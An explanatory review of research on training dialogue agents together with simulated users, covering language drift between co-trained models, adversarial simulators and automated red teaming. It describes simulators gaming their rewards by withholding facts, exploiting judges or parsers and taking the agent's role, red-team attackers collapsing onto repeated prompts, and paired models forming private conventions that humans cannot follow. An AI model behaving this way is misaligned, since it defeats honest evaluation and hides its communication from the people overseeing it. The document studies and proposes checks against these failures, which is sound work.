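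The data came from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations between people, covering seven domains such as hotels, trains and restaurants. The agent chose from 172 dialogue acts and the user from 80, and each could combine several in one turn. The supervised pair succeeded on 49.7% of 1,000 goals and the jointly trained pair on 70.1%. A single value network for the summed reward gave 66.6%, so separating the rewards by role added about 3.5 points.

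Training the user accounted for much of the improvement. Success rose to 60.2% when Takanobu and colleagues trained only the user against a frozen agent, compared with 51.1% when they trained only the agent against a frozen user.

They also tested each side with a strong rule-based partner that it had not trained with. With the rule-based user, joint training raised the supervised agent's success rate from 84.2% to 87.7%, a gain of 3.5 points, compared with 20.4 points for the pair. An earlier method reached 92.1%, but its agent had trained directly with that rule-based user. The simulated user's success rate rose far more, from 51.7% to 83.7% when tested with the rule-based agent, which suggests that joint training mainly improved a poor user.

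For the human evaluation, crowd workers read pairs of conversations about the same goal. The jointly trained agent and simulated user won 64 to 70 of 100 comparisons on task success against each of three alternatives, and lost 6 to 12. No person talked to the agent, so these votes measure the agent and simulated user together, and a user who explains everything clearly makes any agent look better.

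### Rewards for agents and users that write text

In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained an agent and a simulated user that both read and wrote ordinary sentences, again on MultiWOZ. They compared a shared reward for success with separate rewards at every turn. The agent received its per-turn rewards for asking for something new, finding a suitable place or answering correctly, and the simulated user for giving new information, asking about something new or replying correctly.

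Training the agent alone brought most of the improvement. With turn-level rewards, success rose from 58.0% for the supervised pair to 70.3% when only the agent learned and 73.0% when both did. With the shared reward, the figures were 70.7% and 71.6%. Also training the simulated user added 0.9 to 2.7 points, even though each agent was tested with the user it had trained with.

Fourteen people compared conversations from before and after reinforcement learning and judged the later user more human-like in 70.5% of comparisons. Cooperative training can evidently make a simulator more realistic when the original is bad enough. In Tseng and colleagues' experiments with little data, the supervised user failed to answer 47% of the agent's questions. After reinforcement learning, it failed to answer 33% and repeated itself less. Modern language models rarely have such basic faults, so there is less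 room for this kind of improvement.

### JRUD's ten points

Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022) brought pretrained language models into the design with JRUD, described in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*. They built both the user simulator and the dialog system from DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and used a corrected edition of MultiWOZ. Both sides received a reward of 1 for every turn of a successful conversation and 0 for every turn of a failed one.

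The researchers first trained the user simulator over 12,800 conversations with a frozen supervised agent. They then froze the best version of the simulator and trained the agent with it for another 12,800 conversations. They mixed supervised and reinforcement learning updates in equal proportion to keep the agent's language from drifting.

Joint training raised success from 83.0% to 92.9%, a gain of almost ten points. Liu and colleagues also tested the agents with different users, on 1,000 goals each:

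| Agent | With the supervised user | With the trained user |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| Trained with the supervised user | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| Trained with the trained user (JRUD) | 84.1% | 92.9% |

With the unchanged supervised user, the JRUD agent scored 84.1%, only 1.1 points above the supervised agent. A difference that small could easily be chance with 1,000 conversations. Nearly nine of the ten points therefore depended on testing the agent with the user trained alongside it. That user was also easier in general, since it added 3.9 points even for an agent that had never learned from it.

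Each reinforcement-trained agent did better than the other when paired with the simulated user it had trained with. This is the pattern of overfitting to the simulator, and it appeared even though the two users started from the same weights and had the same goals. A simulator from another model family would probably have been a harder test.

JRUD's agent improved somewhat in a test that used neither simulator. Given the user's side of recorded human conversations, it succeeded 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the supervised agent and 70.7% for the one trained with the supervised user. But recorded users can't react to what the agent says, so the test doesn't measure how the agent would handle a live conversation. Liu and colleagues report no test with people.

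Their comparison of rewards also complicates the case for dividing rewards by role. A reward resembling Tseng and colleagues' turn-level design reached 91.6%, slightly below the 92.9% reached with the plain success reward. Rescaling the turn-level reward to between 0 and 1 lowered the result to 86.4%, perhaps because it turned penalties into small positive rewards. All these figures come from agents paired with their own co-trained users, so they don't show which reward produces the better agent.

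Success scores can also rise to near-perfect levels while conversations get worse. In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) trained an agent and a user simulator built on T5, another pretrained language model. Success rose from 91.0% to 97.1%, averaged over five runs, but automatic scores for fluency and coherence fell. One reply gave a restaurant's name and postcode as "Cote is cb21uf", which contains the details the scoring program checks but isn't how anyone would write them.

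### Learning from scratch with two destinations

All these systems began by imitating recorded conversations. Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues (2021) at DiDi Labs, part of the Chinese ride-hailing company, skipped this step in *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play*. They simplified the task enough to analyse it completely. A passenger wants to go to either Starbucks or Peet's and can say either name. The driver hears the name but doesn't know the true destination, and calls one of two driving functions.

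Both receive −1 if the driver goes to the wrong place and +1 if he goes to the right one. They receive an extra 0.1 if the passenger also named the right place.

The researchers ran each of two reinforcement learning methods 100 times from random starting points. A simple policy gradient found the truthful solution in 97 runs and PPO in 84. In the remaining runs, the pair settled on what the paper calls "opposite day", in which the passenger says Peet's to go to Starbucks and the driver understands. This earns 1.0 points instead of 1.1. The bonus for honesty isn't enough to make them switch, because a passenger who starts telling the truth while the driver still expects the opposite goes to the wrong place and loses 2 points.

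In game theory, such a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Arkhangorodsky and colleagues wrote the task as a tree of eight possible outcomes and used standard software to find all seven equilibria in less than a second. In one of them, the passenger always says Starbucks and the driver always goes there, for an average reward of 0.05. The method then picks the equilibrium with the highest reward, which is the truthful one. Reinforcement learning learns only from the conversations it tries, so it can stop at a worse equilibrium without any sign that a better one exists.

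The complete search is practical only with few actions. Liu and Lane's 52 agent actions and 100 user actions give 5,200 possible pairs in one exchange and about 700 trillion sequences over four exchanges. Two language models writing free text have far more possible exchanges.

### From action lists to language models

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) brings equilibrium methods back by treating instruction prompts as the actions and letting the language model write the words. To improve a player's strategy, the program samples new prompts, tests them against the current equilibrium and adds the one with the highest expected reward. The result can only be as good as the sampled prompts, so the method no longer guarantees that it has seen every equilibrium.

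WoLF-PHC is also hard to apply to free-text conversations, because its running average requires a count of visits to each state and two such conversations rarely reach the same state. Policy gradients don't need these counts, and JRUD already applied them to everything the agent generated, including its notes on the user's wishes and its final wording. The agent's success rate with the trained user was 92.9%, compared with 90.6% when reinforcement learning adjusted only the choice of dialogue act.

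Assigning credit to each side separately has also carried over to large language models. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two language models together and computes a reward and an advantage for each, though the second model gives feedback rather than simulating a user.

The role-specific penalties are harder to reproduce. Takanobu and colleagues represented every goal as a list of labelled constraints, so they could tell when a user had asked for information too early. Mei Davis's instruction in τ-bench is a paragraph of prose, so a developer who wanted to penalize her simulator for withholding an order number would first need something like Shim and colleagues' module, which tracks the facts a user has given.

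Testing an agent with several simulated users requires no labelled goals and works unchanged with large language models. A developer can save a copy of the simulator before joint training, then test both the original and the trained agent with each version of the simulator. If the trained agent outperforms the original only with the trained simulator, as JRUD's largely did, the gain is specific to that agent and simulator pair.

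## Preventing a private language between the two models

An agent and a user simulator that learn together may come to use words with meanings that only the two models share. Their joint success rate rises, but a customer who speaks normally gets the wrong result. Researchers call this language drift, and it is a risk whenever both models earn reward for the same outcome.

### Why the reward allows it

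Suppose that simulated customers want either a refund or an exchange and have one phrase for each. The reward is 1 if the agent makes the right change to the order and 0 if it doesn't. Two pairs of models could then behave as follows:

| The customer wants | Ordinary pair | Swapped pair |
|---|---|---|
| A refund | Says "I'd like my money back"; agent issues a refund | Says "I'd like a different one"; agent issues a refund |
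| An exchange | Says "I'd like a different one"; agent makes an exchange | Says "I'd like my money back"; agent makes an exchange |

Both pairs earn full reward in every conversation, but a real customer who asks the swapped agent for her money back gets a replacement. More generally, if U(m | g) is the chance that a user with goal g sends message m, and A(a | m) is the chance that the agent responds with action a, then

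success rate = Σ_g p(g) Σ_m U(m | g) A(a_g | m)

where p(g) is how often each goal occurs and a_g is the right action for it. If both models exchange the roles of two messages, the sum has the same terms in a different order. Reward for success therefore gives the models no reason to prefer the ordinary meanings.

Models that start with ordinary English are unlikely to swap the meanings of two common phrases, because whichever model changed first would fail every time. But they can drift through phrases that have no fixed meaning in the task. A simulated customer might occasionally ask for a refund by saying "please sort this out", which the agent at first sometimes takes as a refund request and sometimes doesn't. If a few of these requests happen to end in refunds, training reinforces the phrase in both models until it means "refund". Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language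 Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, recorded this kind of drift in a toy game with 25 words. The sender started with the right word for one property of an object, and another word gradually replaced it.

### Three kinds of drift

Language can drift in its grammar, in the meaning of its words, or in what a listener infers from them. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, call these structural, semantic and pragmatic drift.

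With structural drift, a simulated customer might write "refund refund bottle bottle". Anyone can spot this error, and a program can detect it by measuring how probable the text is as English. With semantic drift, she might write "I'd like a different one" when she wants a refund. The sentence is correct English, so only someone who knows her goal can spot the error.

Pragmatic drift can occur even when every sentence is fluent and true. For example, a customer writes "I have a problem with my order", and the agent issues a refund because the user simulator it trains with uses that sentence only to request refunds. A human shop employee would have to ask what the customer wanted. To detect this drift, a developer needs a listener that hasn't trained with the speaker.

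### Freezing one side

The simplest precaution is to update only one of the two models, so that the other keeps its original use of words. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) did this in a negotiation game. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has different private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. They bargain in free text, and both score 0 if they don't agree on a split.

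Lewis and colleagues trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved one copy by reinforcement learning over 4,086 conversations with a frozen copy. They froze the partner because the models' language had diverged from human language when they updated both, although they don't report by how much. They also made one supervised update on human dialogue after every four reinforcement learning updates.

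| Agent | Average score with the frozen partner | Average score with people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The planning agent drafts ten messages, simulates how the conversation might continue after each, and sends the one with the best expected score. Both reinforcement-trained agents did much better with the frozen partner but slightly worse with people. They often rephrased the same demand every turn. This worked on the frozen partner, but many people preferred no deal to giving in.

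The planning agent also tended to open with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people in the original data rarely kept bargaining after such a message, so the agent predicted that its partner would accept the counter-offer. Freezing the partner prevents the two models from changing a word's meaning together, but the agent can still learn to exploit words that its partner handles badly, such as "Deal".

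### Penalizing unlikely language

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that let them measure drift directly. One model translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both learn from how well the German matches a human translation. The basic reward doesn't depend on the quality of the English, but the researchers could compare the English with human captions.

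BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human version. After joint training, the German BLEU score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In one example, the English was "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated several more times. The second model turned this into correct German about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table.

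Some of the changes were consistent. One French–English model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human-written English had "child", although no training example connected the two words. The English–German model had learned to translate "punk" as the German word for "child".

To penalize unlikely English, Lee and colleagues added a term to the French–English model's reward:

reward = log p(correct German | English message) + β log p(English message)

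The second probability comes from a separate, frozen language model, and β sets its weight. With a language model trained on WikiText103, a standard text collection, the English score recovered to 21.63. Adding a reward for how well the English matched the image that the caption described raised the English score to 23.65 and the German score from 26.88 to 27.87.

The fluency reward alone produced slightly more probable English than the combined reward did, but the text was further from the correct English caption. This is direct evidence that a fluency penalty can miss changed meanings. Some words still swapped meanings under the fluency reward, though less often than without it. The researchers saw no such swaps once they added the images.

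A penalty for a user simulator can take the user's goal into account. In the refund example, "money back" and "a different one" are about equally natural, so a language model given only the text would not penalize a swap. Suppose the reference is instead the simulator's original model, which is given the same private instruction and produces the ordinary phrase 95% of the time. A simulator that produces the other phrase 95% of the time has a KL divergence of about 2.65 from this reference. The penalty is then about 0.11 with a coefficient of 0.04, and about 0.003 with a coefficient of 0.001.

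Either penalty makes the ordinary convention better overall. But once both models have switched to a new convention, the simulator loses a full point of reward if it alone returns to ordinary language, so the pair stays there, as in Arkhangorodsky and colleagues' "opposite day". The penalty therefore has to act before the new convention is established.

### Mixing in human examples or retraining from a copy

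Lu and colleagues used the same translation game to compare two ways of reminding a model of ordinary language. One is to mix supervised updates on human text into joint training, with a weight α on the supervised part:

total loss = game loss + α × supervised loss

The other is their own method, seeded iterated learning, which repeats a cycle:

1. Copy both models, and train the copies together on the game for 4,000 steps.
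2. Have the copied French–English model translate a set of French captions.
3. Train the original French–English model to imitate those translations for only 200 steps.
4. Freeze that model, and let the original English–German model adapt to it for 300 steps.
5. Start the next cycle from these updated models.

The short imitation phase is meant to pass on the regular patterns in the copy's language but not its oddities. In most cycles, the imitating model's text was more probable as English than the copy's.

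| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None on the game | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| French–English model frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 |
| Joint, no safeguard | 27.11 | 14.50 |
| Joint, supervised weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 |
| Joint, supervised weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| Joint, supervised weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 |

Freezing the French–English model kept the English intact but gave up almost half of the possible gain in German. Seeded iterated learning had the best average German score over five runs, but a supervised weight of 1 came within a point of it, with equally good English and a much simpler procedure. A developer with suitable human dialogue should probably try mixing in supervised training first. Iterated learning is more attractive when that dialogue is scarce or unlike the task, because each cycle generates its own training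 examples.

Iterated learning has to continue for as long as joint training does. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and went on with ordinary joint training, the English deteriorated quickly. They also tried restarting each cycle from the model before any game training, but the German score soon stopped improving. The length of the joint phase between copies also matters. In the toy game, a long phase produced a copy whose language had already drifted, while a very short phase left too little time to learn the task.

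Both methods can miss a consistent change of meaning. If the copy always writes "punk" for "child", the imitating model can learn that as easily as any other word. Supervised updates correct such a change only if the human examples contain the word in a similar situation. To check meaning, Lu and colleagues had a separate model use the English caption to pick the right image out of 20. It succeeded 21.9% of the time before iterated learning and 21.7% after, so the captions had kept their meaning on average. Rare words still came out as nonsense, such as "datawall" in a caption about a man climbing a rock wall.

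### What human listeners understood

Lazaridou and colleagues tested several of these safeguards with people. In their game, a speaker sees two similar cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick the scene described. Guessing succeeds half the time. The researchers trained a listener alongside each speaker, then collected 400 human choices for each speaker on difficult pairs.

| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
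|---|---|---|
| Captioning model with no game training | 77% | 78% |
| Trained on the game from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model trained for reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on the game and on human captions together | 94% | 71% |
| Chooses among a frozen model's captions | 83% | 86% |

The speaker trained from scratch succeeded almost every time with its own listener, but people could only guess what it meant. The KL penalty and the human captions both made the speakers easier to understand, but people still did better with the captioning model that had never played the game. Giving human captions ten times as much weight made the text more probable as English, but human success fell from 71% to 69%.

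The best speaker in the table drew 20 captions from a frozen language model and learned only which one to send. A user simulator could work the same way, with a frozen model drafting several replies and a small trained component choosing among them. This largely prevents structural drift and makes semantic drift less likely, though one version of the method still used "tree" to refer to the ground.

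In a further experiment, pragmatic drift still occurred when the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the scene, so every sentence was fluent and accurate. As Lazaridou and colleagues let joint training adjust more of the two models, success between the models rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%. The four-point fall could just about be chance if each human figure again rests on about 400 choices, but one example illustrates the drift. The speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and its listener still picked the right one.

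Freezing the listener reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions that distinguished the scenes well, then kept it fixed while the speakers learned. Another version of the caption-choosing speaker succeeded with people 81% of the time when trained jointly with the listener, and 86% when trained with the frozen one. But the speaker trained with the frozen listener succeeded with that listener 93% of the time, so some of what it had learned still worked only with its training partner.

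### Rotating partners

A convention that works with only one partner loses its value if the partner keeps changing. Training can therefore keep several partners and draw one for each conversation, so that the agent earns reward only for messages and habits that work with most of them. How well this works depends on how different the partners are.

Private conventions don't require words. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. Agents that trained with copies of themselves did very well together but coordinated badly with people. In one kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots. While a human partner was filling the other pot, an agent would stand waiting for that person to deliver a soup from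 the first. In a circular kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Sixty people each played with an agent that had trained with itself, with a population of agents, or with a simple frozen model that imitated human players. The agents trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher overall than either of the other kinds. Training with a population didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the method repeatedly replaced its worst agents with altered copies of its best, which would tend to make the partners alike.

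People also adapted to the agents. For example, they learned that an agent carrying soup would keep to one route, and they stayed out of its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the differences between agents were smaller with people than with a simulated human partner. A long test with patient people may therefore understate how odd an agent's habits have become.

Training with deliberately different partners seems to work better. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the circular kitchen. Only the agent trained on a variety of conventions beat the average score of a person paired with an expert human player, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

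Rotating partners doesn't prevent the agent from relying on a habit that all the partners share. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with many partners, all of which made the high-scoring onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless. User simulators built from the same language model could cause a similar problem, since they may all phrase a complaint in the same few ways.

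### Evidence from large language models

The experiments on language drift described so far used small recurrent networks, most of which were trained on far less text than a current language model. There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on drift between large language models that train together. These models start out much better at English, so they may be more likely to develop a shared shorthand than to drift into gibberish, but this is a guess.

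Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with different frozen user simulators, then compared the copies in a study with 283 people. The assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model earned more reward in conversations with that model, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, the figure was 58.1%.

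The first assistant also did much worse when Suh and colleagues tested it with the simulator trained on real messages. This is the overfitting to a frozen simulator that Yu and colleagues describe. The study can't show whether two large models would also change the meanings of words if both were learning.

### Testing with a new partner

The most useful warning sign is a growing difference between the agent's success with its training partner and its success with a new one. The new partner may simply be harder to serve, so the developer should also measure the difference for the agent as it was before joint training:

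partner-specific gain = (trained agent's success with training partner − with new partner) − (original agent's success with training partner − with new partner)

In JRUD's results, with the original supervised user as the new partner, the difference was 8.8 points for the trained agent and 3.9 for the original agent, so about 4.9 points of the gain were specific to the trained pair.

That doesn't mean the pair had invented a private language, because the original agent did better with the trained user than with the original user. A private language would have made the trained user harder for an outsider to understand. Success with a new partner matters as well as the gap between partners. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, the KL penalty cut the gap between the speaker's success with its own listener and with people from 20 points to 10, but people still understood that speaker less well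 than they understood the original captioning model.

Scores alone don't show which habit has changed, so someone should also read a sample of conversations. The reader first sees only the simulated customer's messages and says what the customer wants. If the agent identifies the request correctly much more often than the reader does, the agent is probably relying on a private convention. The reader then sees the customer's private instruction and looks for words in the messages that don't fit it, such as "punk" for "child". Most of the sample should come from conversations that earned full reward, because a private convention makes the training pair succeed.

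## Rewarding the simulator for agent failures

A user simulator and an agent that share a reward may adapt too closely to each other. An adversarial simulator instead earns reward when the agent fails. This can uncover weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, but it also rewards the simulator for failures that no agent could have avoided.

### One minus agent success

Let S be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest adversarial reward is

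simulator's reward = 1 − S

Training rewards the agent for raising the average of S and the simulator for lowering it, so the two play a zero-sum game.

This reward is useful because nobody has to describe a difficult user in advance. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, which searches for instructions to a simulated user that make a particular agent fail at a particular task, and penalizes implausible user behavior. With an ordinary simulated user, GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass^4 of 29.6% on 50 retail tasks from τ-bench. Its pass^4 was 26.4% and 30.4% with instructions developed against two smaller models, but 11.2% with instructions developed against GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Users who are hard for one agent may therefore be easy for another, and a fixed list of difficult users will miss some of an agent's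 weaknesses.

The trouble with the reward is easy to see in Mei Davis's case. Suppose her simulator can play her in three ways:

| How Mei behaves | Agent's success rate | Simulator's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her details and asks for the return | 80% | 0.2 |
| Changes her mind after hearing both amounts | 50% | 0.5 |
| Never identifies herself or her order | 0% | 1 |

The agent could learn to handle a change of mind but not a refusal to identify the order, yet the refusal earns the maximum. More generally, if p is the chance that the simulated user leaves the task solvable and q is the agent's chance of success when she does, then

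simulator's average reward = 1 − p × q

The simulator can gain by lowering either number, but only failures that come from a low q teach the agent anything.

The simulator also learns to use this refusal quickly. If the agent succeeds in seven of eight conversations and Mei withholds her details in the eighth, GRPO gives the simulator an advantage of about +2.6 for the refusal and −0.4 for each of the others. As the agent gets better at handling changes of mind, the simulator's reward for changing its mind falls, while its reward for refusing stays at 1. The agent's improvement therefore pushes the simulator towards impossible behaviour. Once every conversation fails, the agent stops learning.

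*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes a similar argument about a game in which a challenger plants bugs in software and a solver repairs them. It argues that the challenger has a dominant or nearly dominant strategy, one that rewards it whatever the solver does, so more training would only help the challenger find it. The paper recommends basing the challenges on real code, keeping the challenger close to its original instructions, and penalizing bugs that no attempt repairs.

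*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu et al., 2025) applied the zero-sum reward to general instructions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model played both a challenger, which wrote instructions, and a solver, which answered them. The challenger's reward was the negative of the solver's average score. In a sample instruction after 500 iterations, the challenger asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. In another after 1,000, it asked for steps to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a 12-litre scuba tank.

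The zero-sum version still improved the model. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, its answers beat the original model's 40.1% of the time. An unchanged model would win about a third of comparisons and tie another third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9%. But in some other experiments, the game eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". They then added a score for the quality of the exchange to both players' rewards. The model trained this way reached 40.6% on the benchmark, and training could continue. A failure reward can therefore help for a while, but developers need to watch for when it stops helping.

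### How a simulator games the reward

A simulator can make the agent fail without presenting a fair difficulty in at least eight ways:

| What the simulator does | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds a fact the agent needs | The agent keeps asking for the same fact | List the required facts and record when the user supplies each one |
| Changes the goal | The user's final request differs from the private instruction | Compare every request with the instruction |
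| Demands the impossible | Every agent fails with this user | Find a sequence of permitted actions that would satisfy the user |
| Ends the conversation too early, or never ends it | Requests are still open at the stop signal, or many conversations reach the turn limit | Record who ended each conversation and what remained undone |
| Writes confusing text | Messages contain repeated words or leave out what they refer to | Ask a person to state the request from the messages alone |
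| Takes the agent's role | The user offers help or reports having changed an account | Hide the speakers' names and ask a reader who wrote each message |
| Exploits the judge or parser | Scores rise with only one judge, or malformed messages precede failures | Rescore a sample with another judge, and count technical errors separately |
| Repeats one successful tactic | Conversations about the same task become nearly identical | Compare their variety with that of the untrained simulator |

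These signs call for a closer look, but they don't prove the simulator is at fault. An agent may keep asking for an order number because it ignored the answer. Some τ-bench instructions tell the user to have second thoughts, so a changed request can be correct. A request the agent can't meet is a fair test if the reward gives credit for declining it, as with the unavailable services that Shim and colleagues added.

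**Withheld facts.** StressSim counts a fact as supplied only if the user states or confirms it before the agent does. With this rule and the other plausibility checks in force, about 48% of the instructions its search found for MultiWOZ and 34% of those for τ-bench made the user hold back a detail until a certain point in the conversation. This can be fair, because an agent that asks the right question will get the detail.

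A language model judge applied these checks, and two people reviewed 100 of its decisions. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a conversation was valid overall, the judge's agreement with the two people was 0.68 and 0.84. The least reliable check was whether the user had supplied all the required facts, which guards against the most obvious form of cheating. There the judge's agreement with the two people was 0.34 and 0.74, and their agreement with each other was 0.53. The judge mostly erred by rejecting conversations that people accepted. That is the safer mistake in a test, but in training it would penalize the simulator for some users who behaved fairly.

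It can be hard to tell whether an agent failed or the simulated user's message was too confusing. In one StressSim conversation, a simulated customer has just booked a restaurant for Sunday and now wants a train on Monday. The customer asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" without mentioning a train, and the agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00. The agent should have asked before changing a confirmed booking, but a human assistant might have misread the question too. The message may have left out the train because one StressSim component plans the user's next move and another writes the message without seeing the conversation.

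**Early endings.** *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards a simulator for stopping once it has met all its sub-goals and penalizes it for stopping sooner. It combines this with rewards for covering the task and for sounding natural:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 1 if the conversation meets three basic conditions and 0 otherwise, so a simulator can't make up for a broken conversation by scoring well on the rest. The paper also found that some simulators never end the conversation. With an adversarial reward, such a simulator would be rewarded whenever the agent runs out of turns and the program counts that as a failure.

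In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), simulators trained with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge learned to write very long messages, repeat recent turns word for word, ask needless questions and put several alternative replies in parentheses. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in the training. Rescoring a sample with a stronger judge is therefore a useful check, even if that judge is too expensive to use throughout training.

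The simulator can also exploit flaws in the scoring program. If the program counts a crashed conversation as an agent failure, it rewards the simulator for any message that causes a crash. Sharma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using tasks where a program can check success from the database. They warn that in tasks where another model judges success, their search might exploit that model.

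### Why learned adversaries repeat themselves

Before researchers trained adversarial customers, they met the last problem in the table in automated red teaming. In this method, one language model writes messages intended to make another misbehave, and a classifier detects whether it did. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) applied it to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Questions from a model with no special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to over 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the same word.

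Perez and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the model from converging on a single question, and the 40% result came from the weakest penalty they tried. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) rewarded variety within each batch of messages. Without that reward, its adversary produced a very narrow set of messages, and one published sample is little more than "would you" repeated.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* why a red-teaming model can end up repeating a few messages. Training makes the messages that work more probable, and the reward doesn't favour equally effective messages that the model hasn't tried. A simulator rewarded only for the agent's failures has the same problem, so it might make every simulated shopper change her mind at the last moment.

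Hong and colleagues compared several ways to make an adversary's messages more varied, using a small GPT-2 model as the adversary. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but produced fewer effective messages, because it held the adversary close to a model that wasn't good at the task. Sampling less probable words more often helped somewhat. A bonus for randomness made little difference on its own, since a model can choose randomly among a handful of old messages. Adding a novelty reward, which falls when a message resembles earlier ones in wording or meaning, worked best. The adversary then produced more varied messages than with ordinary reinforcement learning and was at least as effective. The novelty reward needs a carefully chosen weight, or it will outweigh the original aim.

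Even these results depend on the classifier. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model. In one published example, the classifier assigned a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply politely explaining that a language model can't become a doctor. Some of the 196 successes may therefore be classifier errors that the adversary learned to trigger.

Repetition remains a problem with newer models and training methods. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender together, with a reward only for the attacker's successes. The measure of variety was

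diversity retained = average distance between the trained attacker's messages / the same average for the untrained attacker

Variety here means the distance between messages written for the same target behaviour, after a separate model has converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. After 24 updates, the three runs had lost 37% to 39% of their initial variety. Longer messages tend to look more alike on this measure, and the measured loss was smaller, between 28% and 32%, when messages of similar length were compared.

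Variety rose before it fell in two runs, reaching 1.41 times its starting level after the first update in one and 1.66 times after the second update in the other. A developer who checked only early in training would have concluded that it was making the attacker more varied. The experiment didn't compare these results with training against a frozen defender, so it doesn't show whether co-training caused the loss of variety or whether reinforcement learning alone would have done the same.

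For a user simulator, a developer could generate eight conversations per task before training and again at regular intervals, then compare their average distances in the same way. *J-Zero* (2026) includes a repetition penalty and a format check in its challenger's reward. It describes the resulting game as adversarial but not strictly zero-sum.

### RL-ADA: an adversarial bank customer

*RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) rewards a simulated customer when a customer service agent fails. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, handles calls to a bank. It has to identify the customer, choose one of six tools, explain the result and end the call. The adversarial customer, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, calls about one of 78 problems, such as an unrecognized charge, and tries to make the agent pick the wrong tool.

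The customer's reward has four terms:

customer's reward = format + realism + concealment + agent failure

- **Format** rewards ordinary language instead of computer code.
- **Realism** rewards messages that sound like a real customer and penalizes ones that sound scripted.
- **Concealment** penalizes a message that names the problem directly.
- **Agent failure** rewards the customer when the agent chooses the wrong tool and penalizes it when the agent chooses the right one.

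The first two terms discourage some confusing text and perhaps some role changes. None of the four terms requires the customer to stick to the assigned problem or supply the facts the agent needs, and the concealment term rewards a mild form of withholding. Narayanan and colleagues chose weights that kept early training stable and didn't test the terms separately.

The agent gains 1 point for using the right tool, loses 1 for using a wrong one and loses 1.5 for inventing one. It also loses points for skipping the identity check. A third model, again a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, judges the whole conversation and adds or subtracts up to 2 points. The researchers checked this judge against GPT-4o mini on 38 conversations. The two were about equally good at recognizing whether the agent had solved the problem, scoring 0.81 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because 30 of those conversations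 came from an existing customer-service collection and the other eight were synthetic examples of known quality, the comparison doesn't show how well the judge scores conversations with a simulated customer trained to cause failures.

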